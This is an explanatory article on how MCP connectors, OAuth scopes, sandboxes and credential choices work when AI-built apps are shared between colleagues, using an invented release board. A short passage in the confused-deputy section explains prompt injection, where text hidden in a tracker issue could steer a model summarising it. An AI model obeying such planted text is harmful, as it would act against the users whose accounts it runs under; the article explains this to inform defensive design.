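# Model Context Protocol connectors and permissions in AI-built applications

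## Connectors, generated applications and the permission problem

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard that AI products use to call outside tools and data sources, such as an issue tracker, a calendar or a company's chat channels. Anthropic, which makes the AI system Claude, published it in November 2024. People first used it in conversation, asking Claude questions that it answered by fetching data from a file or database. Anthropic and OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, have since let people use it in small applications that a model writes from a description in ordinary language. The finished page calls the same services whenever somebody opens it.

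The person who opens a generated page is often a colleague of the person who asked for it, and the page's calls then run through the colleague's account. In an invented example, Ana, who manages software releases at a company, has an AI product build a release board that lists issues from the company's tracker and has a button for posting an update to a chat channel. She shares the link with Ben, who has fewer rights than she does, and Chloe, an administrator. Ana is the board's author, and Ben and Chloe are its viewers. When they open the board, Ben sees only the issues his own tracker account can read, while Chloe may see issues that Ana has never had access to. If Ben presses the button, the message is sent from his account.

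The features in this example are real, though the people are made up. OpenAI's *Creating and using ChatGPT Sites*, a help page on the applications that ChatGPT builds and hosts, suggests an issue dashboard as a project. Anthropic's guide to the pages that Claude Code publishes lists posting a message and updating an issue as actions a control on a page may perform.

A clear benefit of this arrangement is that Ben's limits still apply when he views something Ana made. But it also creates the central problem in this subject, because the author chooses what the application does and a model writes the code, while the application acts through the viewer's account. Chloe has the most authority of the three but had no part in deciding what the code contains.

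### Hosts, servers and tools

Before MCP, each AI product needed a custom integration for each new data source. Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* (2024) offered a single standard to replace these integrations. Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026), part of the specification released on 28 July 2026, divides the work among programs called the host, the client and the server.

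The host is the AI product, Claude or ChatGPT in Ana's case. It controls which connections exist, enforces the rules on consent and keeps the full history of the conversation. One or more clients run inside the host, and each communicates with exactly one server. An MCP server is a program that offers a service's data and actions, and it may run on the user's computer or on the internet. It offers them mostly as tools, which are named operations such as "list issues" or "post message". Servers can also supply reference material and ready-made prompts, which matter less here.

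One of the specification's design principles is that a server should receive only the context it needs and should not be able to see into other servers. On the release board, the tracker's server and the chat service's server therefore have no channel between them. Any text from an issue that ends up in a chat message passes through the host, at the request of the code the model wrote for Ana. The protocol keeps the services separate, but it includes no check on whether a page combines them sensibly.

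A connector is a user's or organisation's configured link from an AI product to one outside service, usually through an MCP server. After the user sets it up once, the host can call its tools. Some connectors only read data while others act, and a read-only connector can later gain tools that act. Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026) report that the Microsoft 365 connector went "beyond search" on 7 July 2026, when it gained tools that send email, manage calendar events and create or update files. An administrator has to consent to the larger set of permissions and switch the new tools on before anyone in the organisation can use them.

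### Signing in without handing over a password

A host can list Ben's issues only if the tracker accepts that the host is acting for him. He could give the host his password, but then the host could do everything he can, for as long as the password lasted. OAuth, a family of standards used across the web, avoids this. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* sets out how MCP uses it. Authorisation is optional in the protocol, but implementations that support it and communicate over the web should follow these rules. Servers on the user's own machine generally get their credentials another way.

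Ben adds the tracker to his AI product, and the product's client sends the tracker's MCP server a request with no credential attached. The server refuses it and indicates where to find the authorisation server, the program that handles sign-in and issues credentials. The client opens that program's page in Ben's browser. Ben signs in there, so his password never passes through the AI product, and he approves the access. His browser then carries a code back to the client, which exchanges it for an access token, a credential that lets a program use a service for a user, within limits and for a time. The client attaches this token to every later request it makes to the tracker's server.

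The limits come largely from scopes. A scope is a named limit on what an access token allows; the specification's examples are "files:read" and "files:write". If a client with a token for reading files tries to change one, the server should reject the call and name the missing scope.

On that sign-in page, Ben authorised a client that belongs to the host. OAuth calls him the resource owner, meaning the person whose data is at stake. Ana's board may not have existed yet. When he opens it a month later, the host already has a working connection to his tracker, and the board's calls go through that connection. A separate step therefore has to determine whether the board may use it. Both companies add an approval prompt, in which the host requests the viewer's permission before the application can use the connector.

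### Generated applications, their authors and their viewers

A generated application is a page, dashboard or small program that an AI model writes at someone's request. The two most relevant products here are Claude Code artifacts and ChatGPT Sites. Anthropic describes an artifact as one self-contained web page with no backend, meaning no server-side program. OpenAI allows each Site file storage and a database of up to 10 gigabytes. Both artifacts and Sites start out private, and the author decides who else can open them, although the administrators of a company workspace may also have access to a new Site.

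When an artifact's author publishes a new version, it can replace the old one even for people who already have the page open. The author can instead pin the shared link to a particular version. On company plans, the author can also make a colleague an editor, who can publish versions too. "Author" is therefore slightly imprecise for an application that several people have revised, but it fits the release board, where Ana works alone.

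People who build applications with AI often know little about the code, and the companies sell the products partly on that basis. Anthropic's *Turn ideas into interactive AI-powered apps* (2025) promised applications with "no coding needed". OpenAI's *Codex for every role, tool, and workflow* (2026), which introduced Sites, reported that non-developers made up about 20% of the more than 5 million people who used OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, each week, and that their number was growing more than three times as fast as that of developers. Those figures cover all uses of Codex, so they don't show how many people who build Sites can read a program, but they do make it unsafe to assume that Ana has checked hers line by line.

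Both companies restrict who can use a shared application's connectors. Anyone may open a public artifact, but Anthropic does not run its connector calls for people who haven't signed in or who are outside the author's organisation; they see the page without its live sections. OpenAI requires that the Site be private to a workspace, that the viewer belong to that workspace and that its administrators allow the feature. The usual case is therefore one colleague's application running with another colleague's rights. A stranger can't use this route to collect other companies' data just by publishing a page.

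### From chat to shared applications, 2024 to 2026

David Soria Parra and Justin Spahr-Summers created MCP at Anthropic, which released it as open source on 25 November 2024 with ready-made servers for Google Drive, Slack, GitHub and a few other systems. *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* (Willison, 2024), a blog post from the same day, described servers in this first version as extra processes that the Claude desktop app ran and exchanged messages with. Only the person using the app was involved, so the question of a second person's account didn't arise.

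The permission problem first arose over money. In June 2025 Anthropic let artifacts call Claude, so that a page could generate flashcards on any topic a viewer typed in. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic upgrades Claude with shareable AI apps and experiences* (2025) reported the launch on 25 June. Anthropic's *Build and share AI-powered apps with Claude* (2025) is now dated 25 July, but it lists an update from 17 July. Viewers signed in with their own Claude accounts, and usage counted against their subscriptions at no cost to the artifact's author. These early applications could not call outside services or store data between visits. Both restrictions eased on 21 October 2025, when Anthropic added MCP support and persistent storage to artifacts in the Claude app.

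OpenAI introduced Sites on 2 June 2026 as a preview for business and enterprise customers. OpenAI's early documentation, *Sites*, covered hosting, storage and choosing who could open a site.

In the week of 13 to 17 July 2026, Anthropic extended connector calls to the artifact pages published by Claude Code, its coding agent. Artifacts in the Claude app had supported MCP since October 2025. Anthropic's *Week 29 · July 13–17, 2026* (2026) describes dashboards that show live data and "take actions on demand", with each call using the viewer's own connections. Anthropic also added public links and editor roles for these artifacts that week. Its *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports that by the end of July developers were downloading MCP's software kits more than 400 million times a month, four times the rate at the start of the year.

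Sites gained a similar capability on 29 September, with tighter limits. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu release notes* (2026) record that members of an Enterprise workspace could now build Sites that used connected apps, OpenAI's term for connectors, and that each viewer approved read-only access to their own accounts. The setting was off by default. OpenAI has since lifted the read-only restriction. On its current help page, it tells viewers that a Site may offer "Read and write" and advises them to approve it only if they want the Site to make changes.

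The latest step is a beta that Anthropic's *Turn artifacts into Mac and Windows apps* (2026) announced on 24 November 2026. It lets an artifact have its own icon and window on a computer and still use Claude and the user's connectors. By default, such an app can do only what it could do in a browser. With further permission it can do things such as send notifications, and at the highest permission level it can run programs and read, change or delete files without asking each time.

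### Confused deputies and injected instructions

Part of this problem is older than language models and is known in computer security as the confused deputy, a program that has legitimate authority and is led to use it by someone who lacks it. The term comes from *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988), which tells a story, nearly true by Hardy's account, about a company that sold time on its computers. The company's compiler, a program that translates source code, had permission to write in a system directory so that it could keep usage statistics there. A user told it to write debugging output to a file in the same directory that happened to be the company's billing record, and the compiler overwrote the bills.

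The user could not write to that file, but the compiler could, and it had no way to specify which permission to use for which job. Hardy attributed the fault to "authority stemming from two sources": the company's, for the statistics, and the user's, for the debugging output. He pointed out that every line of the code was correct when it was written. The code became wrong later, when the operators gave the compiler its extra permission.

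The release board is similar to Hardy's compiler case but not identical. When Chloe opens the board, her authority becomes available to instructions that Ana commissioned, and if those instructions reach an issue that Ana could not read, Ana's choices have had effects beyond her own permissions. But the compiler's user supplied only a file name to a program he had not written, whereas Ana supplied the program. Hardy used another term, Trojan horse, for that kind of case and treated it as the companion problem. A person who runs a program gives it their authority, and the program may do something that person never wanted. A dishonest author would be building a Trojan horse, but an honest one may still build a deputy that somebody else can confuse, for example by choosing what goes into the tracker.

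One way to do that is prompt injection, which is text in data that a model reads and wrongly follows as an instruction. A language model receives both its user's request and the material it is working on as text, and nothing in that text reliably marks which parts carry the user's authority. A sentence in a web page, an email or an issue can therefore steer a model that was only meant to summarise it. When Claude reads an artifact that someone else made, Anthropic guards against this by giving Claude a summary of the page that reports any instructions in it instead of passing them on. Whether the release board is exposed depends on how Ana had it built. If its code only lists issues, no model will act on an instruction hidden in an issue title when Ben opens the page. If the board also has Claude summarise the week's issues, Claude reads whatever people have typed into the tracker, and some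 trackers take reports from customers.

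## How a shared application calls a connector for its viewer

Ana's release board makes no connector call for Ben until he opens it, but some of the limits on that call were set when she published the board. Anthropic has published more than OpenAI about the route such a call takes, so suppose first that the board is a Claude Code artifact.

### What publication fixes

Ana tells Claude which connectors to use and what data she wants. Claude writes the page and, as part of publishing it, a declaration listing the connectors the page may call. According to Anthropic, the page can't call any others. If the declaration lists only the tracker and the chat service, the page can't reach Ben's calendar, even if he has connected it to Claude.

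The declaration also names tools. When a connector's tools are available in Ana's session, Claude Code checks the declared names against the real ones, warns Claude about any that don't match, and refuses to publish if none do. This helps catch calls that mistake an operation for a tool, which can happen when a connector is a gateway that puts many operations behind a few tools. Such calls return nothing. Anthropic's guide doesn't specify whether the host would also refuse a call to a real tool that the declaration omits, so the only documented limit is on which connectors a page can call.

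A declaration can include only connectors from the author's Claude account. Many developers also configure local MCP servers in Claude Code, often as programs on their own computers. Claude can use these while it builds the page, but Anthropic doesn't let the published page call them. The guide gives no reason, but it may be that Claude's website makes every call through the viewer's account. The website can't reach a server that runs only on Ana's laptop, and Ben's account has no connection to it.

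Data from a local server can still end up on the board as a snapshot. Suppose Claude reads test results through Ana's local server and writes "14 failed tests" at the top of the page. That figure is now part of the page's text, so everyone who opens the board sees it, whatever their own permissions. A live section can look exactly the same, but what it shows Ben depends on what his account can read.

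### The sandbox around the page

When Ben follows Ana's link, his browser opens a viewer on Claude's website. The header shows the board's title, and the title menu includes Ana's name. The board appears below the header, and Anthropic loads it from a sandboxed origin on a separate domain.

An origin is roughly the protocol and domain name a page comes from. Browsers normally prevent code from one origin from reading the pages, cookies or stored data of another. Ben is signed in to Claude's website, so code running on that website's origin might be able to read his conversations or make requests in his name. The board's code runs on a different origin and has no such access, so Claude's website has to make the call that fetches Ben's issues.

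A second barrier is the content security policy, a set of rules sent to the browser with a page that limits where the page can load material from and what it can connect to. Anthropic describes its policy for artifacts as strict. An artifact can load JavaScript libraries, such as charting packages, from only five public hosts, and it can load typefaces from Google Fonts.

In July 2026, Anthropic's guide also described connector calls as a published page's "only path to outside data". The current version omits that sentence, but the only outside material it lists is fonts and libraries.

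Claude's viewer blocks any download that a page starts by itself, so a board that offers its issues as a spreadsheet file needs a separate downloads capability, which Claude also declares at publication. All these limits apply regardless of the quality of the page's code, because the browser and the viewer enforce them from outside the page.

### Ben loads the list

The board has now loaded, with its headings in place and a gap where the issues should be. The call that fills the gap goes like this:

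1. The board's code requests the tool "list issues" on the tracker connector.
2. This is the board's first connector call for Ben, so the host, Claude's website, requests his permission.
3. Ben agrees. The host calls the tracker's MCP server through the connection that Ben set up for himself, using his access token.
4. The server returns the issues that Ben's tracker account can read.
5. The host passes the result to the board, and the board's code draws the list.
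6. Ben's browser keeps a copy of the result.

The board never receives Ben's token (Anthropic says the page "never sees anyone's credentials"). Code that obtained the token could send it elsewhere and use it until it expired, and neither the declaration nor the host would restrict that use. Without the token, the board can act for Ben only through the host and only while he has the page open.

The board does receive the data, and it may receive more than it displays. A tool's developers decide what it returns, so "List issues" might return each issue's description, comments and reporter even if the board shows only titles. The undisplayed data is still in the page's memory, where the code can read it. Ben therefore can't tell from a promise about credentials what the code does with his issues.

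The page can call the connector again whenever it loads, at a set interval, or when Ben uses a refresh control. If it uses an interval, it keeps making calls through his account as long as the tab is open, even if he does nothing. The copy in his browser speeds up the next visit because the board can show the old results first, then replace them with fresh ones. Ben may therefore briefly see an issue that someone has closed since his last visit, or one he no longer has permission to read.

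This cache, which holds connector responses in one viewer's browser, is separate from the storage that artifacts can use to keep data between visits. Anthropic's *What are artifacts and how do I use them?* describes two kinds of storage, one private to each person and one shared by everyone who uses the artifact, with a limit of 20 megabytes of text per artifact. The artifact's builder decides which data goes in each kind.

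Sometimes the list stays empty. Anthropic gives four causes for viewers inside the organisation:

- Ben has not connected the tracker to his own Claude account.
- He declined the permission request, which blocks the calls until he reloads the page.
- An owner of the organisation's Claude account has turned off connector calls from artifacts. The same switch covers artifacts made in Claude conversations.
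- The page calls tools that the connector doesn't have.

The last fault also leaves the section empty for Ana, so she can notice it. The first two affect only Ben, so her copy of the board will look normal. Anthropic therefore advises authors to have Claude put a fallback message in each live section, naming the connector that section needs.

### Ben presses the button

Ben selects an issue and presses "Post update". The board's code builds a request with the tool name "post message", the channel, and a text that includes the issue's title. The host sends the request to the chat service's MCP server through Ben's connection, and the service posts the message from his account. The board receives the response and can show Ben that the message went out.

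Much of this works as it did for the list, and Ben has to connect the chat service to the board just as he had to connect the tracker. But pressing the button changes something in another service, where colleagues can see the change and closing the page doesn't undo it. The button also combines two connectors, though each service receives only an ordinary request from Ben.

Ben sees the button's label before he presses it. The code chooses the channel and the text, and a well-made board would show him both first, but that depends on how Claude built it. Some connector tools need a person's approval for every action, and Anthropic doesn't make these available to artifacts. If "post message" is one of them, Ben's button won't work. Otherwise, his earlier approval of the board's tools allows the post.

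That exclusion keeps artifacts from calling the most closely guarded tools. Artifacts can use only tools that don't need a new decision from the viewer each time.

### Public links

Anthropic changed its rule on public links during 2026. In July, it did not allow authors on any plan to use a public link to share an artifact that called connectors. Members of a company plan could share such an artifact with colleagues. People on the individual Pro and Max plans could share artifacts only by public link, so they could not share one that called connectors.

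By November Anthropic had removed that ban. Ana can now give her board a public link if an organisation owner has turned on public sharing, which is off by default on company plans. The live sections work only for signed-in colleagues. Anyone else sees the rest of the page, with Ana's name replaced by the label "Content is user-generated and unverified."

The rule now depends on the viewer instead of the page. Ana can share one link with both customers, who see the release dates written into the page, and colleagues, who also see the live list. But she has more to check before she shares it, because outsiders, who couldn't open the board at all in July, can now read everything in it that isn't live, including the snapshot of 14 failed tests.

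The guide doesn't explain who counts as a member of the organisation when the author is an individual Pro subscriber, so it is unclear which of that author's visitors, if any, could see live data.

According to Anthropic's *Use live artifacts in Claude Cowork*, live artifacts made before 19 August 2026 in Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, still follow a stricter rule, which lets their creators share them only inside the organisation. These artifacts also run on the viewer's access, and any part that needs a data source the viewer can't reach shows an error.

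### The same board as a ChatGPT Site

Suppose Ana builds the board in ChatGPT instead. ChatGPT uses her connections while it builds and previews the Site, so the preview shows her issues and can't show her what Ben will see. OpenAI recommends that she publish the Site privately and have one teammate test it before she shares it more widely.

When Ben opens the Site and it requests access, he signs in with his ChatGPT account and reviews the requested data and actions. He then chooses which of his connected accounts the Site may use and how much access to allow, and returns to the Site. The list needs only read access, but the button needs "Read and write", if the Site offers that option. If Ben refuses all access, he can still use any parts of the Site that don't need it.

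Ben's approval is only one condition among several. OpenAI's *Managing ChatGPT Sites for your workspace* gives administrators a checklist for cases where a Site can't use a member's app. It refers to plugins, which are installable packages that can contain a connected app, and to tenants. A company's tenant sits above its workspaces in OpenAI's system, and not every workspace has one. Applied to Ben and the tracker, the full checklist is:

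| Level | Condition |
|---|---|
| Workspace | Connected-app access for Sites is available in the workspace. |
| Tenant | If the workspace has a tenant, the tenant allows Sites to use connected apps. |
| Workspace | The setting "Allow site visitors to use this plugin" is on for the tracker's plugin. |
| Workspace | The tracker's app is itself on for the workspace. |
| Site | The Site is private to the workspace, and Ben belongs to that workspace. |
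| Viewer | Ben has connected the tracker and selected the account he means to use. |
| Viewer | Ben has signed in, reviewed the permissions the Site requests and approved them. |
| Tracker | Ben's tracker account has the permissions that the call requires. |

Some of these conditions hold by default. On Business plans, Sites can use any available plugin unless an administrator has chosen otherwise, while on Enterprise plans an administrator has to turn each one on. When OpenAI introduced the tenant control on 24 September 2026, it was off by default during the preview for administrators. By late October, OpenAI allowed access wherever a company had not saved its own policy. A company that never saved a policy may therefore have gone from blocking connected apps at this level to permitting them, though the plugin switches and each viewer's approval still apply.

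Anthropic's public artifacts keep their live sections for the author's colleagues, but an OpenAI Site has to be private to the workspace before anyone can use connected apps in it. If Ana wants to show customers the release dates, she needs a second, public Site. She can also invite named people outside the company to view the private one, but OpenAI doesn't count them as workspace members, so the connected apps won't work for them.

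OpenAI's *ChatGPT Sites* (2026), a guide dated 2 June and still current in early July, said that Sites "cannot connect directly to live data today". As a workaround, it suggested a scheduled automation that collected updates for the Site's author to review before refreshing the Site, so every viewer saw the same snapshot. Connected apps removed the limit on live data on 29 September.

Scheduled updates still exist, but they can't use a viewer's access. An approval that Ben gives while using the board doesn't extend to a task that runs in the background, so if Ana schedules a nightly update of the Site, the task needs its own data connection.

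OpenAI has published less than Anthropic about what happens between the page and the tracker. A Site's server-side code runs on OpenAI-managed hosting and can use secrets, such as passwords for other services. OpenAI's guides for users and administrators cover who has to agree to what, but they don't explain whether a connected app's results pass through that code or whether the code ever handles a token. The guides also don't offer an assurance like Anthropic's that the page never receives credentials.

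Unlike artifacts, Sites can also use a tunnel to reach a service on the company's private network, such as an internal stock system, without exposing that service to the internet. The company's IT staff run a small OpenAI program that carries requests and responses between the Site and the service. The private service applies its own access controls, and OpenAI notes that a tunnel doesn't change what viewers have allowed through their connected apps.

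### Interfaces that come from the service

A connector can also supply its own interface. MCP Apps, an extension to the protocol, lets an MCP server provide a small web page to go with a tool. For example, someone who asks Claude about sales figures could get a chart inside the conversation and filter it by region without typing a new question each time.

Maintainers at OpenAI and Anthropic wrote the proposal with the creators of MCP-UI, an earlier community project. Model Context Protocol (2025) published it on 21 November 2025, and it became the protocol's first official extension on 26 January 2026. Model Context Protocol (2026) listed Claude among the products that supported it that day and said ChatGPT would follow the same week.

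*SEP-1865* (Salomon, Yosef and colleagues, 2025) describes the relay between page and host in more detail than Anthropic's guide to artifacts. The server registers its page in advance and links it to a tool. When the model calls the tool, the host fetches the page, displays it in a sandbox and sends the tool's result to the page. If the user then clicks a control, the page sends the host a tool call in MCP's own message format. The host can forward the call to the server and return the answer to the page. Model Context Protocol's *MCP Apps Overview* compares the page to an MCP client, with the host as its proxy. The page has no access to the host's cookies or storage.

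Salomon and colleagues also set rules for the sandbox. A host that is itself a web page must run the sandbox on a different origin from its own. The server lists the outside domains its page needs, and the host builds the content security policy from that list. If the server lists none, the page can't connect to any outside domain. The host may tighten the policy further but must never allow a domain the server didn't list. According to the guide to the Model Context Protocol's Python toolkit, the list is only a request, which the host may refuse.

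Each tool also has a setting that allows the model, the page or both (the default) to call it. The host must reject calls from the page to a model-only tool. A server can also reserve a tool for its page, such as one that runs a refresh button, and the host then leaves that tool off the model's list.

Under Salomon and colleagues' specification, a host may block a call that comes from the page or get the user's consent first, but it doesn't have to do either. Two products can therefore both follow the specification and differ on whether a click in the chart brings up a consent request.

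An MCP App and Ana's board both run in a sandbox and depend on the host for their calls, but their code comes from different sources. The tracker company supplies its own interface along with its tools. Ben sees that interface in his own conversation after choosing to connect the tracker, and he already trusts the company with his issue data. MCP's guidance is that users should vet a server before connecting it, since its interface is code they didn't write. Ben could reasonably do that for an established company, but it is harder to vet a page that Claude wrote for a colleague last week and may rewrite tomorrow.

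A page in an MCP App can call tools only on the server that supplied it, so the tracker's own interface can't post directly to Ben's chat channel. Ana's board can, because its declaration covers both services. The MCP App may still reach other services indirectly, because it can send messages into the conversation and add to the context that the model reads, and the model may have Ben's other connectors available.

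## Whose account does the work: the viewer's, the author's or a shared one

Artifacts and Sites make connector calls through the account of whoever has the page open. Some other products for sharing dashboards and AI agents run every query with the author's permissions, and some use a service account, which belongs to a program or organisation rather than one person. A few let the author or an administrator choose which account to use.

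Suppose the company's tracker holds 100 issues. Ana can read 80 of them, and Ben can read 40 of those 80. An administrator has created a service account for the board that can read all 100. The board's code requests every issue that the account it uses can read, so what Ben sees depends on the account. Or he may be looking at a copy of the issues that Claude wrote into the page while building it for Ana.

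| Source of the list | Issues Ben sees | Of those, issues he can't open in the tracker | What he can change, if the board has a control for it | Name in the tracker's log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ben's account | 40 | 0 | Whatever Ben's account can change | Ben |
| Ana's account | 80 | 40 | Whatever Ana's account can change | Ana |
| Service account | 100 | 60 | Whatever the service account can change | The service account |
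| Copy that Claude saved while building the board | 80, as they stood that day | 40 | Nothing | Ana, on the day of building |

The service account also shows Ben 20 issues that Ana can't read, so she would be publishing information she has never seen.

### The viewer's account

Snowflake sells software that companies use to store and query their data. Its AI assistant, CoWork, lets people save and share charts, and each saved chart keeps the query that produced it. When a colleague opens the chart, Snowflake runs the query with that colleague's credentials and applies the company's rules on which rows the person may read and which values to mask. Two people can therefore see different results in the same chart.

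On the release board, Ana could tell a meeting that 80 issues remain while Ben, looking at the same link, counts 40. Ben may not notice anything wrong, because a list of 40 issues looks complete, whereas an empty list would look like a fault. Any total or percentage that the board calculates from his list also looks complete.

The same limits apply to what a viewer can change. GeekRadar's *Canva opens its design tools to more AI assistants* (2026) gives the example of a concert poster with the wrong door time. A connected assistant can correct the time for a designer who can edit the file in Canva, an online design tool, but not for a promoter with a view-only link.

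Canva requires everyone who uses its MCP server to do so through their own account. In *Troubleshooting and common questions*, Canva tells developers that they can't set up one account for all their users, because people have different rights to designs and brand materials. Its *Usage policy* extends the rule to agents that one person builds and others use. The builder may share only the agent's configuration and logic, and each user must sign in to their own Canva account before running it. The agent must not use another person's token or carry data over from one user to the next. Canva acknowledges that it can't continuously monitor everything its partners do, so it relies partly on audits and the threat of suspension.

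The service's log shows the viewer's name because the calls carry the viewer's credentials. If Ben presses "Post update" and the message is wrong, the chat service's log shows Ben's name, even though the wording came from code that Claude wrote for Ana. Ana's name may not appear in the log.

This arrangement also lets the author's application use the viewer's permissions. If Chloe, as an administrator, can read all 100 issues, the board's code receives all 100 when she opens the board, including the 20 that Ana cannot read.

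A programming mistake can also defeat per-viewer access. Posit Connect is a server on which data analysts publish interactive applications, and it can fetch data with each viewer's credentials. Posit's *Snowflake connection patterns on Connect using viewer OAuth authentication* warns developers to open the database connection inside the code that runs separately for each visit. Code outside that part runs when the application starts, before any viewer has provided a credential. A connection opened there may fail, which the developer will notice. If it succeeds, all viewers share it, and the limits on each person's access no longer apply. An artifact has no server-side program, so this mistake cannot occur there.

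Posit doesn't support viewer credentials for static pages or for pages that people can open without signing in. Neither has an identified viewer when the code fetches the data.

### The author's account

Using the viewer's account can leave people without information that their colleagues want them to have. *Limited internal access to Artifacts created using gainsight connector/MCP* (Gaby, July 2026) describes a dashboard that Gaby made with Claude from data in Gainsight, the software that runs her company's customer community. The client success team, for whom she built it, couldn't see it because the connector gave very limited access to anyone who wasn't an administrator or community manager. Those roles came with editing rights that she didn't want to give to a large group of untrained people.

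A Gainsight product manager replied that the restriction was intentional for now. The company was working on narrower roles, including dedicated permissions for MCP, and he expected them within one or two months. One forum post can't show how common the problem is, but it does support sharing an author's access, because a viewer may need one summary when the only role that provides it also gives access to much more.

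Duffy ran into a similar problem in January 2026 while building an agent in Microsoft Copilot Studio. He wanted colleagues to get answers that included data from ServiceNow, a system for managing IT requests, and he thought his own read-only access was enough. He eventually found a setting that made the agent use his credentials for everyone.

If Ben needs only the number of open issues, using Ana's access to get him that number gives him less access than a new role in the tracker would. This holds only if the issues are counted before the data reaches Ben's browser, because a page can receive more data than it displays.

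Dashboards from Databricks, another data software company, run viewers' queries with the publisher's data permissions by default. The company warns in *Share a dashboard* that this "might expose data to users who have not been granted direct access". Publishers can instead choose to use each viewer's own data permissions, although the publisher's credentials still give access to the computing power. People working on an unpublished draft always see data under their own permissions, so a colleague editing a dashboard may see less in the draft than a viewer sees in the published version.

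By default, the dashboard's sharing list largely determines who can read the publisher's data. The publisher can name a few people or open the dashboard to everyone in the company's Databricks account. Viewers without editing rights can filter and explore the results but can't change the dashboard or its datasets, so the main risk is that they see data they shouldn't.

Viewers can also start to see more without anybody editing the page. If Ana later joins a security project and gains access to 10 more issues, a board that lists everything she can read will show those issues to Ben too. Hardy's compiler became dangerous in much the same way when it gained an extra permission.

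In Copilot Studio, viewers can also act with the author's rights. The author, whom Microsoft calls the maker, can attach a tool to an agent using personal credentials. Microsoft warns that users might then retrieve information or perform actions that only the maker's account permits. Pentyala (2025) demonstrated this with an agent that registers people. The user fills in a card, and the agent uses the maker's connection to create a record in Dataverse, Microsoft's business database. Before such an agent goes live, Copilot Studio shows the maker a warning that anyone it is shared with "can use the original author's credentials to access information or complete a task".

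If Ben uses an agent that creates a database record with Ana's credentials, the database's log would normally attribute the record to Ana and omit Ben's name. Ana may not know that anyone used the agent that day. An investigator would need records from the agent's side to find out who did.

Copilot Studio currently has two default settings that affect whose credentials a tool uses. Each tool defaults to the user's own credentials, according to a January 2026 Microsoft guide quoted by StackOne, an integration vendor. The administrator setting allows both user and maker credentials by default, so a maker can switch a tool to the maker's account unless an administrator has blocked that option. Microsoft scheduled the block for general release on 25 August 2026 and said it would be off by default, according to a notice reposted by the company Itelio.

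Turning on the block immediately makes every tool in the affected agents require the user's credentials, including tools in agents that people already use. Users then have to sign in to the services involved. Agents that run on a schedule or in the background stop working because no user is present to sign in.

Microsoft recommends using the maker's own credentials for low-risk uses, such as finding a support team's phone number for a postcode or fetching a weather forecast, and the user's credentials where access to the data has to be restricted. A release board with 40 issues that Ben can't open belongs in the second group. Some security staff look for agents whose MCP tools use a maker's credentials with *Copilot Studio AI Agents*, a ready-made search for Microsoft's monitoring product Sentinel. The search recommends replacing those credentials with managed identities, which are accounts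 for software.

### A service account

Sometimes the viewer has no account in the connected service and no reason to open one. GeekRadar describes a ticketing company whose product makes a social media card whenever a venue lists a show. The venue's manager enters a date and a band name. Asking every manager to sign in to Canva would only add a step.

In early November 2026, Canva announced a separate arrangement for products like this, called service accounts. They work with Canva's REST APIs, the interfaces that other companies' software can call directly. Canva's *Authentication* explains that the product gets an access token with its own ID and secret, so its customers never sign in to Canva. Requests use credits from the pool of the team that runs the product. A developer has to choose between a service account and user sign-in when creating the app, and can't switch later. Canva's *Quickstart*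 confirms that people who use the company's MCP server still have to sign in individually.

The venue manager sees the finished card and whatever else the ticketing company chooses to show. The manager can change only what the product has controls for, within the permissions the company requested from Canva. Requests for every venue reach Canva from the same app, so the token doesn't identify the venue. The ticketing company therefore has to keep its own record of who asked for each card and prevent venues from accessing each other's material.

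Claude Tag applies the same idea in a workplace. It is a version of Claude, now in public beta, that a team can call on in its Slack channels. An administrator gives Claude its own account in each service and chooses the channels where it can use that account. Everyone who asks in a channel then gets the same access. In *Agent identity in Claude Tag*, Anthropic accepts that a channel member without access to a code repository can ask Claude to read it if the channel's settings give Claude access.

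Anthropic gives two reasons for not acting as the user. Claude may carry out a scheduled task long after the person who requested it has logged off, and when several people direct the same piece of work, no single person's permissions are always the right ones. The first reason is stronger, and background agents in Copilot Studio that fail without a maker's credentials also need an account that works when nobody is there. The second is somewhat weaker than it was, because Claude Tag can now use a member's own connectors for a request that the member makes in a channel. Claude asks the member for permission first and can't use those connectors for other people's requests. *Claude Tag*, a set of notes on a personal website, dates this change to 24 September 2026.

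A service account doesn't have to be as powerful as the one in the invented example. Anthropic tells administrators who connect Claude Tag to a company's Snowflake data to create a dedicated user with a read-only role, limited to the databases Claude should query. An administrator could give the release board an account that can read only the issues for the next release. The account's access would be narrower than Ana's and would not change when she moved to another project.

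The default for where Claude can use such an account is much broader. The first credential that an administrator adds for a service on the general connectors page works in every workspace and channel as soon as they save it, unless they narrow it beforehand. Anthropic notes that administrators can limit a channel to what its least-privileged member may see, but it also reports that the teams getting the most from Claude give it generous access from the start. If Ben and Ana share a channel, the cautious approach gives Claude access to 40 issues. A generous grant could give it access to all 100, and Ben could ask about any of them.

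#### Finding out who asked

When an app uses a service account, the connected service may not show who made a request. For example, when Claude acts as itself in Claude Tag, its Slack posts come from the Claude app, its code changes list a Claude app as the author, and other services record the service account the administrator created. Anthropic says there is "no per-action log of every task and who asked". *Claude Tag* lists an audit log that includes the requester of each task, but Anthropic's documentation is the better guide to its product.

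An investigator can often work out from other records who asked Claude to do something. Requests and replies appear in Slack threads that anyone in the channel can read, and code changes link back to the thread where they started. Scheduled tasks show which member set them up. Companies on the Enterprise plan that have enabled Anthropic's Compliance API can also retrieve transcripts of Claude's sessions, including prompts and tool calls. Anthropic's export of network activity is less dependable because it can miss network requests.

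The service account lets security staff see at once that software made the change and cut off that software without locking Ana out of the tracker. If the board uses Ana's credentials instead, a log entry under her name may refer to something she did herself or to something Ben did through her board.

#### Checking the viewer's rights as well

A service account can fetch the data while a second check limits what each person receives. OpenAI's *App Security Whitepaper* (2026) describes this for apps that index a company's files for ChatGPT. An administrator authorises the app with a privileged account, and OpenAI builds an encrypted index of the files and copies their permissions. ChatGPT then shows each user only the content those permissions allow. If the release board worked this way, Ben would see 40 issues even though the account behind it could read 100.

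The check depends on an up-to-date copy of the permissions. OpenAI refreshes its copy every hour, so someone who loses access to a file might still get results from it until the next refresh. Anthropic plans a comparable check for Claude Tag, in which Claude would act only if both the channel's settings and the requester's own permissions allowed it. Until then, Claude can summarise a document for Ben in a channel even if his own account can't open it.

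### Data saved into the page

These arrangements apply only to live calls, and a snapshot in the page looks the same to every viewer. If Claude has written Ana's 80 issues into the board, the tracker doesn't receive a request when Ben reads them, so it can't block him or record that he looked.

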